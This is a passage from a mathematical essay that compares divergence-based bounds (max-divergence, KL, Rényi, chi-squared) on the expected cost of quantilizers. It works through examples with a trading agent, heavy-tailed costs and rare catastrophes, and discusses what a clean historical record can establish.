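
This bound is simple but often useless. When the KL divergence is 2 or more, the right side is at least b, the maximum cost. For a flat quantilizer, this happens whenever q is below about 0.135. For the trading agent, whose costs go up to 70, the formula gives a bound of 70.2 at q = 0.1.

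A better version uses the mean as well as the range when bounding the exponential moment. The curve exp(λc) bends upwards, so between 0 and b it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Averaging that line under γ, for a mean cost of at most k, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\frac{1}{\lambda}\left\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)+\log\left(1+\frac{k}{b}\big(e^{\lambda b}-1\big)\right)\right\}.$$

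The worst case is a cost that is always either 0 or b, like a biased coin that comes up heads with probability k/b. With the best λ, the bound is b times the highest heads probability that another coin can have within the given KL divergence of the first. For the trading agent, this bound is 43.1, not much above the 40.2 from the full list of costs.

The same choice between accuracy and simplicity comes up in PAC-Bayes. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe a tight bound for losses between 0 and 1 that uses the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a looser bound with a square root, which is easier to interpret.

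For a flat quantilizer, even the coin version of the KL bound is never tighter than the smaller of k/q and b. If every costly action costs b and lies in the quantilizer's chosen set, the quantilizer's mean cost is k/q (as long as this is below b), so the KL bound cannot be lower than this. The KL bound can be tighter than the 1/q bound when a large atom lowers the KL divergence but not the max-divergence, as in the earlier example of a 0.1-quantilizer with a KL divergence of 0.76. If k is a tenth of b in that example, the 1/q bound gives b and the KL bound gives about 0.60b.

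### A small KL divergence with a large cost

All these bounds require a known, finite upper bound on the cost's exponential moment under γ. Without one, a small KL divergence guarantees very little.

Suppose an event has a base probability of one in a million. A policy follows γ 99% of the time and brings about the event the other 1% of the time, without changing the relative probabilities of the actions that cause it. The event is then about 10,000 times as likely as before, and everything else is 0.99 times as likely. The KL divergence is

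$$0.010001\times\log(10{,}001)+0.989999\times\log(0.99)\approx 0.0921-0.0099=0.082.$$

If the event costs 1,000,000 and everything else costs nothing, the mean cost is 1 under γ and about 10,001 under the policy. A flat quantilizer with the same KL divergence would have q = 0.92 and could raise the mean cost by at most 9%.

The divergence is so small because the density ratio of 10,001 enters it as a logarithm, 9.2, with a weight of only 1%, while the expected cost scales with the ratio itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the divergence from moving probability α onto an outcome of base probability p as α·log(α/p). This gives 0.092 here, which is slightly too high because it leaves out the small reduction in the probability of everything else. The approximation shows why limiting KL protects poorly against rare events. If the event were a thousand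 times rarer, at one in a billion, moving the same 1% onto it would add only 0.069 to the divergence but make the event ten million times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

This is all consistent with the Donsker–Varadhan formula. With a cost of a million, the exponential moment is enormous unless λ is tiny. At λ = 1 its logarithm is about 999,986, so the bound is close to a million. The best λ is about 9.2 millionths, which gives a bound of 10,001. This equals the policy's expected cost because the policy is γ reweighted by the exponential of λ times the cost, the case in which the formula holds with equality.

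The sub-Gaussian bound gives a wrong limit only if the value used for σ is too small. The standard deviation of this cost under γ is 1,000. Using it as σ would give a limit of 1 + 1,000 × √(2 × 0.082), or about 406, but the actual cost is almost 25 times that. The sub-Gaussian σ is never smaller than the standard deviation, and for rare catastrophes it can be far larger.

Could a cleverer proof do without the exponential moment? Mroueh quotes a result from a textbook by Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart that rules this out. If the bound μ + σ√(2·KL) holds for every policy with a finite KL divergence, then the cost's exponential moments satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition for every positive λ. The formula gives a short proof:

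$$\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{\lambda(c-\mu)}\big]=\sup_Q\Big\{\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[c]-\mu\big)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\gamma)\Big\}\le\sup_{K\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\sigma\sqrt{2K}-K\Big\}=\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This plays the same part for the KL bound as Taylor's converse does for the 1/q bound.

### When no exponential moment is finite

E_γ[exp(λc)] is infinite for every positive λ when the probability of large costs falls more slowly than any exponential, as with a power law. Kwa and colleagues call such distributions *heavy-tailed* and prove that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high mean reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The same result applies to costs. They also prove that for light-tailed distributions the mean is bounded whenever the KL divergence is, and approaches its base value as the divergence goes to zero.

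Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of values above t to some constant divided by t. For example, take the power law with mean 1 in which doubling a cost makes it a quarter as likely to be exceeded. The base probability of a cost above one million is then 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Raising that probability to 10⁻⁴ increases the mean cost from 1 to about 201, with a KL divergence of only 0.0019. With a threshold of one billion and a new probability of 10⁻⁷, the mean cost is still about 201, and the KL divergence is below 3 × 10⁻⁶.

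The expected cost can be infinite. Suppose 1% of the time the policy draws instead from actions whose costs follow a heavier power law with the same minimum, in which doubling a cost only halves the chance of exceeding it. This power law has an infinite mean, but the policy's KL divergence from γ is at most 0.0031. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) raises the same problem for risk estimates. The distributions within a fixed KL divergence of a model with a finite mean may include some with infinite means.

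On a finite list of actions, every cost is bounded and every exponential moment is finite, so strictly speaking no cost is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed model fits it well. This is sensible because the one-in-a-million event has a finite exponential moment, yet the KL divergence still gives no useful limit. Data may also be insufficient to determine which model is right. *What's in a ball?* (2015), which studies model uncertainty in finance and elsewhere, warns that someone who has chosen one heavy-tailed model typically cannot rule out others.

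The KL bound is weak for rare events even when the cost can only be 0 or 1, which keeps all its exponential moments finite. Suppose an event has a base probability of one in a million and the policy is a flat 0.01-quantilizer. The 1/q bound limits the event's probability to one in 10,000. The best bound from the KL divergence alone is 38%, because another policy with the same divergence causes the event with that probability. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) notes that the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives tight bounds for ordinary probabilities and averages but is not useful for rare events. The paper replaces the KL divergence with Rényi divergences of higher order.

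## The Rényi versions between KL and max-divergence

The 1/q bound uses only the mean of the unknown cost c, but it requires a cap on the density ratio w. The KL bound avoids this requirement but uses an exponential moment of c, which is enormous or infinite when catastrophes are rare. Rényi divergences of orders between 1 and infinity give intermediate bounds that use ordinary moments of c, such as the mean of its square.

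### Hölder's inequality

Pick an order α above 1 and set p = α/(α − 1), so that 1/α + 1/p = 1. Order 2 gives p = 2, order 3 gives p = 1.5, and p falls towards 1 as α grows. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product using the α-th moment of one factor and the p-th moment of the other. For w and c, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w\,c]\le\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w^\alpha]\big)^{1/\alpha}\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^p]\big)^{1/p}=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha(Q\|\gamma)\Big)\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^p]\big)^{1/p}.$$

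The last step rewrites the first factor using the definition of D_α. Bégin, Germain and colleagues gave this inequality and proof in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence* (2016). *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) interprets the exponential factor as the penalty for changing from one distribution to the other.

Bégin and colleagues state the result for any measurable function, but a fractional power of a negative number is generally not real. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) restates it with the condition that the function is non-negative. The right side can be finite even when the function is unbounded, though Bégin and colleagues dismiss the inequality in that case because they take the right side to be infinite. For example, an exponentially distributed cost with mean 1 is unbounded, but its p-th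 moment is Γ(p + 1), or p! for whole numbers, which is always finite.

For a q-quantilizer, w is at most 1/q and has mean 1, so the mean of w^α is at most q^(1−α). The bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le q^{-1/p}\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^p]\big)^{1/p}.$$

Setting p = 1 gives the 1/q bound, which implies all the others. Applied to c^p, it limits the mean of c^p under Q to 1/q times its mean under γ, and the p-th power of the mean of c under Q is at most the mean of c^p under Q.

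The next table shows the result for quantilizers with flat density ratios and two cost distributions with mean 1, the exponential and a power law in which the probability that the cost exceeds c falls as 1/c². "Best p" is the p that gives the smallest bound.

| q | 1/q bound | Exponential costs, p = 2 | Exponential costs, best p | Exponential costs, KL bound | Power-law costs, best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
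| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.68 | 1.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.47 | 3.89 | 4.89 | 5.76 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 14.1 | 6.45 | 7.64 | 22.8 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 44.7 | 8.92 | 10.23 | 83.4 |

The best p for exponential costs rises from 1.4 at q = 0.5 to 8.4 at q = 0.001. For the power law, p must stay below 2 because the second moment is infinite. The KL bound is infinite for the power law at every q.

With exponential costs, the best Hölder bound is smaller than the KL bound in every row. For a flat quantilizer it can never be larger. Let B be the smallest Hölder bound over whole-number values of p. Then the mean of c^p under γ is at least qB^p for each of them, and this also holds at p = 0, since q is at most 1. Expanding the exponential as a power series gives

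$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{\lambda c}\big]=\sum_{p=0}^{\infty}\frac{\lambda^p\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^p]}{p!}\;\ge\;q\sum_{p=0}^{\infty}\frac{(\lambda B)^p}{p!}=q\,e^{\lambda B}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the KL bound, (log(1/q) + log E_γ[exp(λc)])/λ, is at least B for every λ. This argument requires the divergence to be log(1/q) at every order. When a policy's KL divergence is well below its higher-order divergences, the KL bound can be smaller.

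Bégin and colleagues compared the KL and Rényi change-of-measure steps experimentally. They trained weighted votes of simple classifiers on a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms and measured how much each step of a PAC-Bayes proof loosened the final bound. With weak classifiers, the Rényi step was much tighter than the KL step, but later steps removed most of this gain, so the final bounds were only slightly tighter. A Rényi order of 1.1, which corresponds to p = 11, was close to the best choice.

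### The Rényi form of the Donsker–Varadhan formula

Atar and colleagues proved a version of the Donsker–Varadhan formula for Rényi divergences. For a bounded function g and an order α above 1, it is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{\alpha g}\big]=\sup_Q\Big\{\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{(\alpha-1)g}\big]-\frac{1}{\alpha}D_\alpha(Q\|\gamma)\Big\}.$$

Only one policy attains the supremum. It is γ reweighted by e^g, the same policy as in the original formula.

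Atar and colleagues' statement has no factor 1/α in front of the divergence because their definition of Rényi divergence, D_α/α, already includes it. Birrell, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences*, use the same convention and point out the difference.

Mixing up the two conventions can produce a false bound. For the trading agent's 0.05-quantilizer, D₂ is log 20, or 2.996, and the cost has a second moment of 50.1. The Hölder bound at order 2 is therefore √20 × √50.1 = 31.7. Using half of D₂ by mistake would give 15.0, which is less than the quantilizer's actual mean cost of 18.

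Anantharam (2017), in *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences*, derives the formula from the ordinary Donsker–Varadhan formula. The derivation uses a third distribution μ and the identity

$$D_\alpha(Q\|\gamma)=\sup_{\mu}\big\{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\gamma)-p\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|Q)\big\},$$

where p is again α/(α − 1), and μ ranges over distributions that take only actions Q can take. Applying the ordinary formula under Q gives a μ for which log E_Q[exp((α − 1)g)] equals (α − 1)E_μ[g] − KL(μ‖Q). Applying it under γ with the same μ shows that log E_γ[exp(αg)] is at least αE_μ[g] − KL(μ‖γ). Divide the first by α − 1 and the second by α, then subtract. The averages of g cancel, and what remains is at most D_α/α by the identity.

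The identity also helps explain how the order α affects the divergence. The penalty for moving μ away from Q is set by p. As α approaches 1, p grows without limit, so μ has to stay at Q, which gives the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, p falls to 1 and μ can concentrate on the action with the largest density ratio. For the 0.1-quantilizer, putting all of μ on action A gives log 100 − log 10 = log 10, the max-divergence.

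To recover the Hölder bound, set the *test function* g to (log c)/(α − 1). Then exp((α − 1)g) is c and exp(αg) is c^p, so for any policy Q the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\frac{1}{\alpha}D_\alpha(Q\|\gamma)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^p].$$

Multiplying by α − 1 and exponentiating gives the Hölder bound. Since log c can be unbounded, this step uses Atar and colleagues' corollary extending the inequality to any measurable function. Where c is zero, log c is undefined, but one can add a small positive constant to c and let that constant shrink to zero.

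The substitution also shows that the Hölder bound is exact if and only if the policy's density ratio is proportional to c^(1/(α−1)). At order 2, this means that an action with twice the cost has twice the density ratio.

As α goes to infinity, p goes to 1 and the bound becomes exp(D∞) times the mean cost. Kurri and colleagues take the same limit in the variational formula, after replacing exp(αg) with a non-negative function f. They obtain the identity used earlier, in which the max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest possible ratio of E_Q[f] to E_γ[f]. *Function-space regularized Rényi divergences* (2022) describes this identity as a generalization of Donsker–Varadhan.

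The limit as α falls to 1 depends on the test function g. If g stays fixed at λc, the left side of the inequality becomes λE_Q[c], D_α becomes the KL divergence, and the result is the KL bound. On an infinite set of actions, this requires D_α and the exponential moment to be finite for some α above 1. If g is (log c)/(α − 1) instead, p goes to infinity, and the bound rises to the largest cost possible under γ. The KL bound is therefore not a limit of the Hölder bounds, although both come from the same formula.

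λc at higher orders is of little use for bounding the mean cost. Bégin and colleagues show that it gives the KL bound with D_α in place of the KL divergence, which can only make the bound looser. The higher order adds a limit on the exponential moment of the cost under Q, which was Atar and colleagues' purpose.

Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, also state the power-moment inequality for orders between 0 and 1. For these orders p is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality and gives a lower bound on the expected cost.

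### Order 2 and the variance of the cost

At order 2, both exponents are 2 and Hölder's inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The corresponding divergence is the *chi-squared divergence*, the variance of the density ratio under γ:

$$\chi^2(Q\|\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[(w-1)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w^2]-1.$$

It is related to the Rényi divergence by D₂ = log(1 + χ²). *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Randomized Learning with Application to Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) uses this relation to write the bound as

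$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(Q\|\gamma)\big)\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^2]}.$$

This bound is loose for policies close to γ. Under γ, the trading agent's cost has a mean of 1 and a second moment of 50.1, so if the agent followed γ exactly, its expected cost would be 1 but the bound would be √50.1 ≈ 7.1.

Subtracting the means first avoids the problem. The change in expected cost is the covariance of w and c under γ, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. Hence

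$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]\le\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]+\sqrt{\chi^2(Q\|\gamma)\,\mathrm{Var}_\gamma[c]}.$$

When Q equals γ, the divergence is zero and the variance form of the bound equals the mean cost. The variance form is never larger than the second-moment form. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the cost, and χ for the square root of the divergence. The variance form is μ + χσ and the second-moment form is √((1 + χ²)(μ² + σ²)), so the inequality again follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to the pairs (1, χ) and (μ, σ). The two forms are equal only when σ = χμ.

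The next table applies these bounds to the trading agent, with the earlier mixture in the last column.

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 | Maximizer | 90% γ, 10% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 6.5 | 19 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Actual mean cost | 9.5 | 18 | 70 | 7.9 |
| Max-divergence bound | 10 | 20 | 100 | 10.9 |
| Second-moment bound | 19.4 | 31.7 | 70.8 | 9.98 |
| Variance bound | 18.9 | 31.5 | 70.7 | 7.97 |

The variance bound is almost exact for the mixture because w and c are both high on action A and vary little elsewhere. For the two quantilizers, the 1/q bound is better.

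A quantilizer without atoms has χ² = 1/q − 1, so the variance bound is μ + σ√(1/q − 1). The 1/q bound is μ/q, or μ + μ(1/q − 1), so the variance bound is smaller exactly when σ < μ√(1/q − 1). At q = 0.1, that means a standard deviation below 3 times the mean, and at q = 0.01, below about 9.95 times the mean.

If designers know only μ and σ, the smaller of the two bounds is also the exact worst case. When σ is at most χμ, the worst cost function has one value on the actions the quantilizer keeps and a lower value on the rest:

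$$c=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1-q}{q}}\ \text{ on the kept actions},\qquad c=\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\ \text{ elsewhere}.$$

This cost function has the required mean and standard deviation, and the quantilizer's expected cost under it equals the variance bound. Its lower value reaches zero when σ = χμ. For any larger σ, the worst case puts all the cost on the kept actions and spreads it unevenly among them, which gives an expected cost of μ/q.

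Order 2 is also sensitive to the kind of change that barely affects KL. For the earlier policy that causes a one-in-a-million event 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only 0.082, but χ² is 100. The cost has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1,000, so the variance bound is 1 + 10 × 1,000, or about 10,000, which is the policy's actual expected cost.

Ohnishi and Honorio's 2020 catalogue includes both order-2 bounds. It credits the second-moment form to a 2014 paper by Honorio and Jaakkola, and lists the variance form as the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality, which statisticians usually use to show that an estimator's variance cannot be too small. Ohnishi and Honorio extend the variance form to other orders:

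$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[c]-\mu\big|\le\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma|w-1|^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma|c-\mu|^p\big)^{1/p}.$$

They also give a bound that adds the terms instead of multiplying them, μ + χ² + σ²/4. Applying it to t times the cost and dividing by t gives μ + χ²/t + tσ²/4, which is smallest at t = 2χ/σ, where it equals μ + χσ again. The catalogue's "α-divergence" follows yet another convention, (E_γ[w^α] − 1)/(α(α − 1)), so its values need converting before use in the formulas here.

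### Norms of the density ratio and of the cost

(E_γ[c^p])^(1/p) is the *p-norm* of the cost. Raising p gives more weight to the largest costs, and the norm approaches the maximum as p goes to infinity. Hölder's inequality pairs the α-norm of the density ratio with the p-norm of the cost, where 1/α + 1/p = 1, so raising one exponent lowers the other. If we control more of the density ratio's upper tail, we therefore need fewer moments of the cost.

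The table below shows the trade for a flat 0.01-quantilizer and exponential costs with mean 1.

| Order α | p | α-norm of w | p-norm of c | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 21.5 | 1.21 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.41 | 14.1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.64 | 1.82 | 8.43 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.52 | 4.91 | 7.46 |
| 1 | ∞ | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |

The 1-norm of w is its mean, which is 1 for every policy. It therefore doesn't measure how far Q has moved, so a bound at that end requires a maximum cost. The KL divergence is the mean of w log w under γ. Because w log w grows slightly faster than w, the KL bound requires an exponential moment of the cost instead of a maximum. It follows from the inequality wh ≤ w log w − w + e^h, which holds for any non-negative w and any real number h. Averaging this inequality under γ gives the version of the KL bound with E_γ[e^h] − 1 in Ohnishi and Honorio's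 catalogue.

Intermediate orders are most useful when the KL bound is infinite and the max-divergence bound is very loose. The earlier policy raises the probability of a power-law cost above one million from 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁴, which gives a mean cost of about 201. The largest density ratio is 400 million, so the max-divergence bound is also 400 million. The KL bound is infinite because the cost has no finite exponential moment, and the order-2 bound is infinite because the cost has infinite variance. But the cost's p-th moment is finite for p below 2, and p = 1.94, which corresponds to a Rényi order of about 2.06, gives a bound of 955.

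That choice of p depends on knowing the tail of the cost distribution well. If doubling a cost threshold divided the chance of exceeding it by 3 instead of 4, the moment at p = 1.94 would be infinite, and only values of p below about 1.58 would give a bound.

### Probabilities of events

For a cost that is 1 when an event B happens and 0 otherwise, every power of the cost equals the cost itself. The Hölder bound becomes

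$$Q(B)\le\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha(Q\|\gamma)\Big)\,\gamma(B)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

For a flat quantilizer, the right side is (γ(B)/q)^((α−1)/α). If an event has a base probability of one in a million, KL alone limits its probability under a 0.01-quantilizer to 38%. Order 2 lowers that limit to 1%, order 3 to 0.22% and order 10 to 0.025%. The max-divergence limit is 0.01%, so there is no reason to use a finite order when the cap on w is known.

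Finite orders matter when the density ratio has no cap. Atar and colleagues consider Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, that starts at zero and runs for one unit of time. The probability that it rises above 4 is 6.33 × 10⁻⁵, and adding a steady upward drift of 0.1 raises this to 9.4 × 10⁻⁵. The density ratio between the two processes has no upper limit, so the max-divergence bound is useless. The KL divergence is 0.005, but on its own it allows a probability of about 0.2%. The Rényi divergence of order α is 0.005α, and the bound it gives is smallest when α is about 44, where it is 9.8 × 10⁻⁵.

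Liu and colleagues sharpen the Rényi version by also counting the cases in which the event does not happen. They treat the event as a coin that comes up heads with probability Q(B) under the policy and γ(B) under the base distribution. Reducing each action to heads or tails cannot increase the divergence, so

$$Q(B)^\alpha\gamma(B)^{1-\alpha}+\big(1-Q(B)\big)^\alpha\big(1-\gamma(B)\big)^{1-\alpha}\le e^{(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(Q\|\gamma)}.$$

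Dropping the second term on the left gives the Hölder bound. Keeping it at order 2 gives the variance bound for an event B, γ(B) + √(χ²γ(B)(1 − γ(B))). According to the paper's comparison, the KL and chi-squared versions match the best earlier results, and the versions for other orders above 1 are tighter than earlier ones.

The extra term matters most for policies close to γ. For the mixture that takes action A an extra 10% of the time, the order-2 Hölder bound on the probability of A is 0.141. The sharper version gives 0.109, which is the exact probability. It is exact because the density ratio has one value on A and another on everything else, so recording only whether the action is A loses no information. For the 0.01-quantilizer and the one-in-a-million event, the term lowers the order-2 limit only from 1% to 0.995%.

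## What each bound requires you to know about the cost

All of these bounds apply to a quantilizer. Which one is smallest depends on how the unknown cost c is spread over the base distribution γ, but designers can use a bound only if they know enough about c to compute it.

### Three costs at q = 0.01

A 0.01-quantilizer on a continuous range of actions has a density ratio of 100 on the actions it keeps and 0 elsewhere. Its divergence of every order is log 100, or 4.605.

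The first example cost has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The second has a *Pareto* distribution, a power law that is never below 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5). In the third example, the only source of cost is a catastrophe that costs 1,000,000 and has a base probability of one in a million.

| | Exponential | Pareto | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1.67 | 1 |
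| Second moment | 2 | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.49 | 1,000 |
| Conditional value at risk | 5.61 | 10.5 | 100 |
| KL bound | 7.64 | infinite | 381,000 |
| Order-2 bound, second-moment form | 14.1 | 22.4 | 10,000 |
| Order-2 bound, variance form | 10.9 | 16.5 | 9,951 |
| Max-divergence bound | 100 | 167 | 100 |

The worst-case expected cost is exactly the conditional value at risk, which here is the mean cost of the costliest hundredth of γ. An exponential cost exceeds 4.605 with probability 0.01, and by 1 on average when it does, so its worst case is 5.605. For the Pareto cost, the costliest hundredth starts at 100^0.4 = 6.31, and costs above that level average 5/3 of it, so the worst case is 10.5. The quantilizer can raise the catastrophe's probability to one in 10,000, for an expected cost of 100.

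The max-divergence bound is 100 times the mean. The second-moment bound is the square root of 100 times the second moment, which gives √200 (about 14.1), √500 (about 22.4) and √100,000,000 (10,000). The variance bound is the mean plus √99 (about 9.95) standard deviations.

The KL bound is the smallest value of (4.605 + log E_γ[exp(λc)])/λ over positive λ. For the exponential cost, the best λ is 0.869, which gives (4.605 + 2.033)/0.869 = 7.64. For the catastrophe, the best λ is 0.00001333, which gives (4.605 + 0.480)/0.00001333, or about 381,000. For the Pareto cost, E_γ[exp(λc)] is infinite for every positive λ, so the bound is infinite.

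Choosing the best Rényi order for each cost lowers the bound to the earlier 6.45 for the exponential cost and to 21.2 for the Pareto cost, where the best order is about 1.85. For the catastrophe, no finite order gives as tight a bound as the max-divergence.

### Why the ranking reverses

For the exponential cost, KL gives the smallest of the three kinds of bound and the max-divergence gives the largest, but for the catastrophe the order is reversed.

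The max-divergence bound covers the case where all of the cost falls on the hundredth of γ that the quantilizer keeps. The costliest hundredth accounts for only 5.6% of the mean exponential cost and 6.3% of the mean Pareto cost, so the bound is about 18 times too high for the exponential and 16 times too high for the Pareto. For the catastrophe, that hundredth accounts for all of the mean cost, so the bound is exact.

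A cost that equals b on a set of actions with base probability π, and zero elsewhere, illustrates what the higher moments add. The Hölder bound for this cost is b(π/q)^(1/p).

When π equals q, every p gives b. A cost of 100 on exactly one hundredth of γ therefore has a bound of 100 from the mean, the second moment and the KL divergence. When π is smaller than q, taking a higher root of π/q brings it closer to 1 and the bound closer to b. For the catastrophe, the bound is 100 at p = 1, 10,000 at p = 2 and 46,400 at p = 3. But when costs are spread over much more than a fraction q of γ, their higher moments are small enough to rule out the concentrated cost that the mean alone allows.

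At order 2, the second-moment bound is tighter than the max-divergence bound exactly when the second moment divided by the squared mean is less than 1/q. Here 1/q is 100, and the ratio is 2 for the exponential cost, 1.8 for the Pareto cost and a million for the catastrophe, so the second-moment bound is tighter for the first two but not for the catastrophe.

Real costs may combine both patterns. Suppose an agent causes exponentially distributed everyday losses and, independently, the rare catastrophe. The mean total cost is 2, so the max-divergence bound is 200, while the KL bound is above 381,000. Because expectations add, designers can instead apply the KL bound to the everyday losses and the max-divergence bound to the catastrophe. The two bounds sum to 107.6, close to the true worst case of 105.6.

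If the cost doesn't come in labelled parts, it can be split by size. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe a PAC-Bayes method, due to Alquier, that splits each loss at a level a. It applies a bound for bounded losses to the part up to a and accounts for the excess separately. For a quantilizer, Rockafellar's formula for the conditional value at risk splits the cost similarly.

### Knowing the policy and knowing only its divergence

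For a known quantilizer, all the bounds hold at once, and designers can use the smallest one whose assumption about the cost they trust. If they know only one divergence for a policy, such as the KL divergence that developers often report when they fine-tune a language model, they can use only the bounds of that order and lower orders. A KL divergence of log 100 puts no limit on the divergences of higher order, which may even be infinite. A divergence of log 100 at order 2 does limit the KL divergence, because divergences never fall as the order rises, but it does not limit the max-divergence.

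Pichler and Schlotter (2018), in *Entropy Based Risk Measures*, study the worst expected loss over all distributions whose Rényi divergence of a given order from a reference is at most log(1/q). They assume that the distribution of losses under the reference is known. With p = α/(α − 1) as before, the worst case for orders above 1 is

$$\min_t\Big\{t+q^{-1/p}\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\max(0,\,c-t)^p]\big)^{1/p}\Big\}.$$

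Setting t to zero gives the Hölder bound, so the best t gives a bound at least as tight. At p = 1 the formula is Rockafellar's. For the exponential cost at order 2, the best t is 3.91 and the worst case is 3.91 + 2.00 = 5.91. For the Pareto cost, the best t is 3.08 and the worst case is 15.4. The next table gives the exact worst cases for a divergence of at most log 100.

| Divergence limited to log 100 | Exponential | Pareto | Rare catastrophe |
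|---|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 5.61 | 10.5 | 100 |
| Order 2 | 5.91 | 15.4 | 9,951 |
| KL | 7.64 | infinite | 381,000 |

If designers know the whole distribution of the cost, a limit on the max-divergence is always at least as useful as the same limit on a divergence of any other order. Pichler and Schlotter prove that the worst case falls or stays the same as the order rises, whatever the cost. The ranking reverses in the earlier table because the max-divergence bound there uses only the mean of the cost.

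The difference is greatest for rare events. The next table compares the limits on an event's probability. The KL column uses the earlier bound for a cost that is either 0 or b, with b = 1, and the order-2 column uses the variance form with χ² = 99. Liu and colleagues derive both bounds.

| Base probability of the event | Max-divergence log 100 | Order-2 divergence log 100 | KL divergence log 100 |
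|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.00995 | 0.38 |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁷ | 0.00031 | 0.25 |
| 1 in a trillion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 | 0.18 |

Each of these limits is achievable. For example, a policy that causes the one-in-a-million event 38% of the time, and otherwise follows γ, has a KL divergence of log 100. It makes the event 381,000 times as likely as γ does. If the event were a thousand times rarer under γ, the max-divergence limit would be divided by 1,000 and the order-2 limit by about 32, but the KL limit would only fall from 38% to 25%.

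### What a clean record establishes

Designers could try to learn about the cost by watching people act. Suppose that people have made n independent decisions under γ without causing a certain catastrophe. If its base probability were π, the chance of such a record would be (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$\pi=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\log 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the record contains no catastrophes, the base probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one catastrophe and about 6.3/n after two.

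For a q-quantilizer the limit becomes 3/(nq). After 10,000 clean decisions, the limit per decision is 0.0003 for the base distribution and 0.03 for a 0.01-quantilizer. With 300 decisions or fewer, there is no useful limit for this quantilizer, and lowering its limit to one in a million would take 300 million clean decisions. The limits are weaker if designers know only that a policy's divergence is log 100. After 10,000 clean decisions, the limit is 0.17 if that divergence has order 2 and 0.65 if it is the KL divergence.

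Testing the quantilizer on the same data would not give a tighter limit than multiplying by 1/q. If there are no ties, a recorded decision that scores in the top hundredth of γ is a random draw from the 0.01-quantilizer. A record of 10,000 decisions contains about 100 of these, and 100 draws with no failures also give a limit of 3/100. But the limit from the whole record holds for every proxy utility, so designers can change the score without collecting new data.

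The calculation holds only if the decisions are independent. If the conditions for a market crash arise in one year out of 20, 95% of single-year records will contain no crash, however many decisions people made that year.

### Why the mean needs a limit on severity

A record with no catastrophes bounds their probability but not their cost. An event with a probability of one in a million under γ has a 99% chance of never occurring in 10,000 decisions. If it costs a billion, the mean cost under γ is 1,000, and the mean cost under a 0.01-quantilizer could be 100,000.

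Bahadur and Savage showed in 1956 that this problem affects every statistical method. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents the theorem for data that can take arbitrarily large positive and negative values: a confidence interval for the mean that is valid for every distribution with a finite mean must have infinite expected length. The proof takes any distribution and adds an extreme value with a tiny probability ε, chosen to move the mean to any desired number y. The chance that n samples include the extreme value is at most nε, so the distribution of the data barely changes, yet the interval must now contain y.

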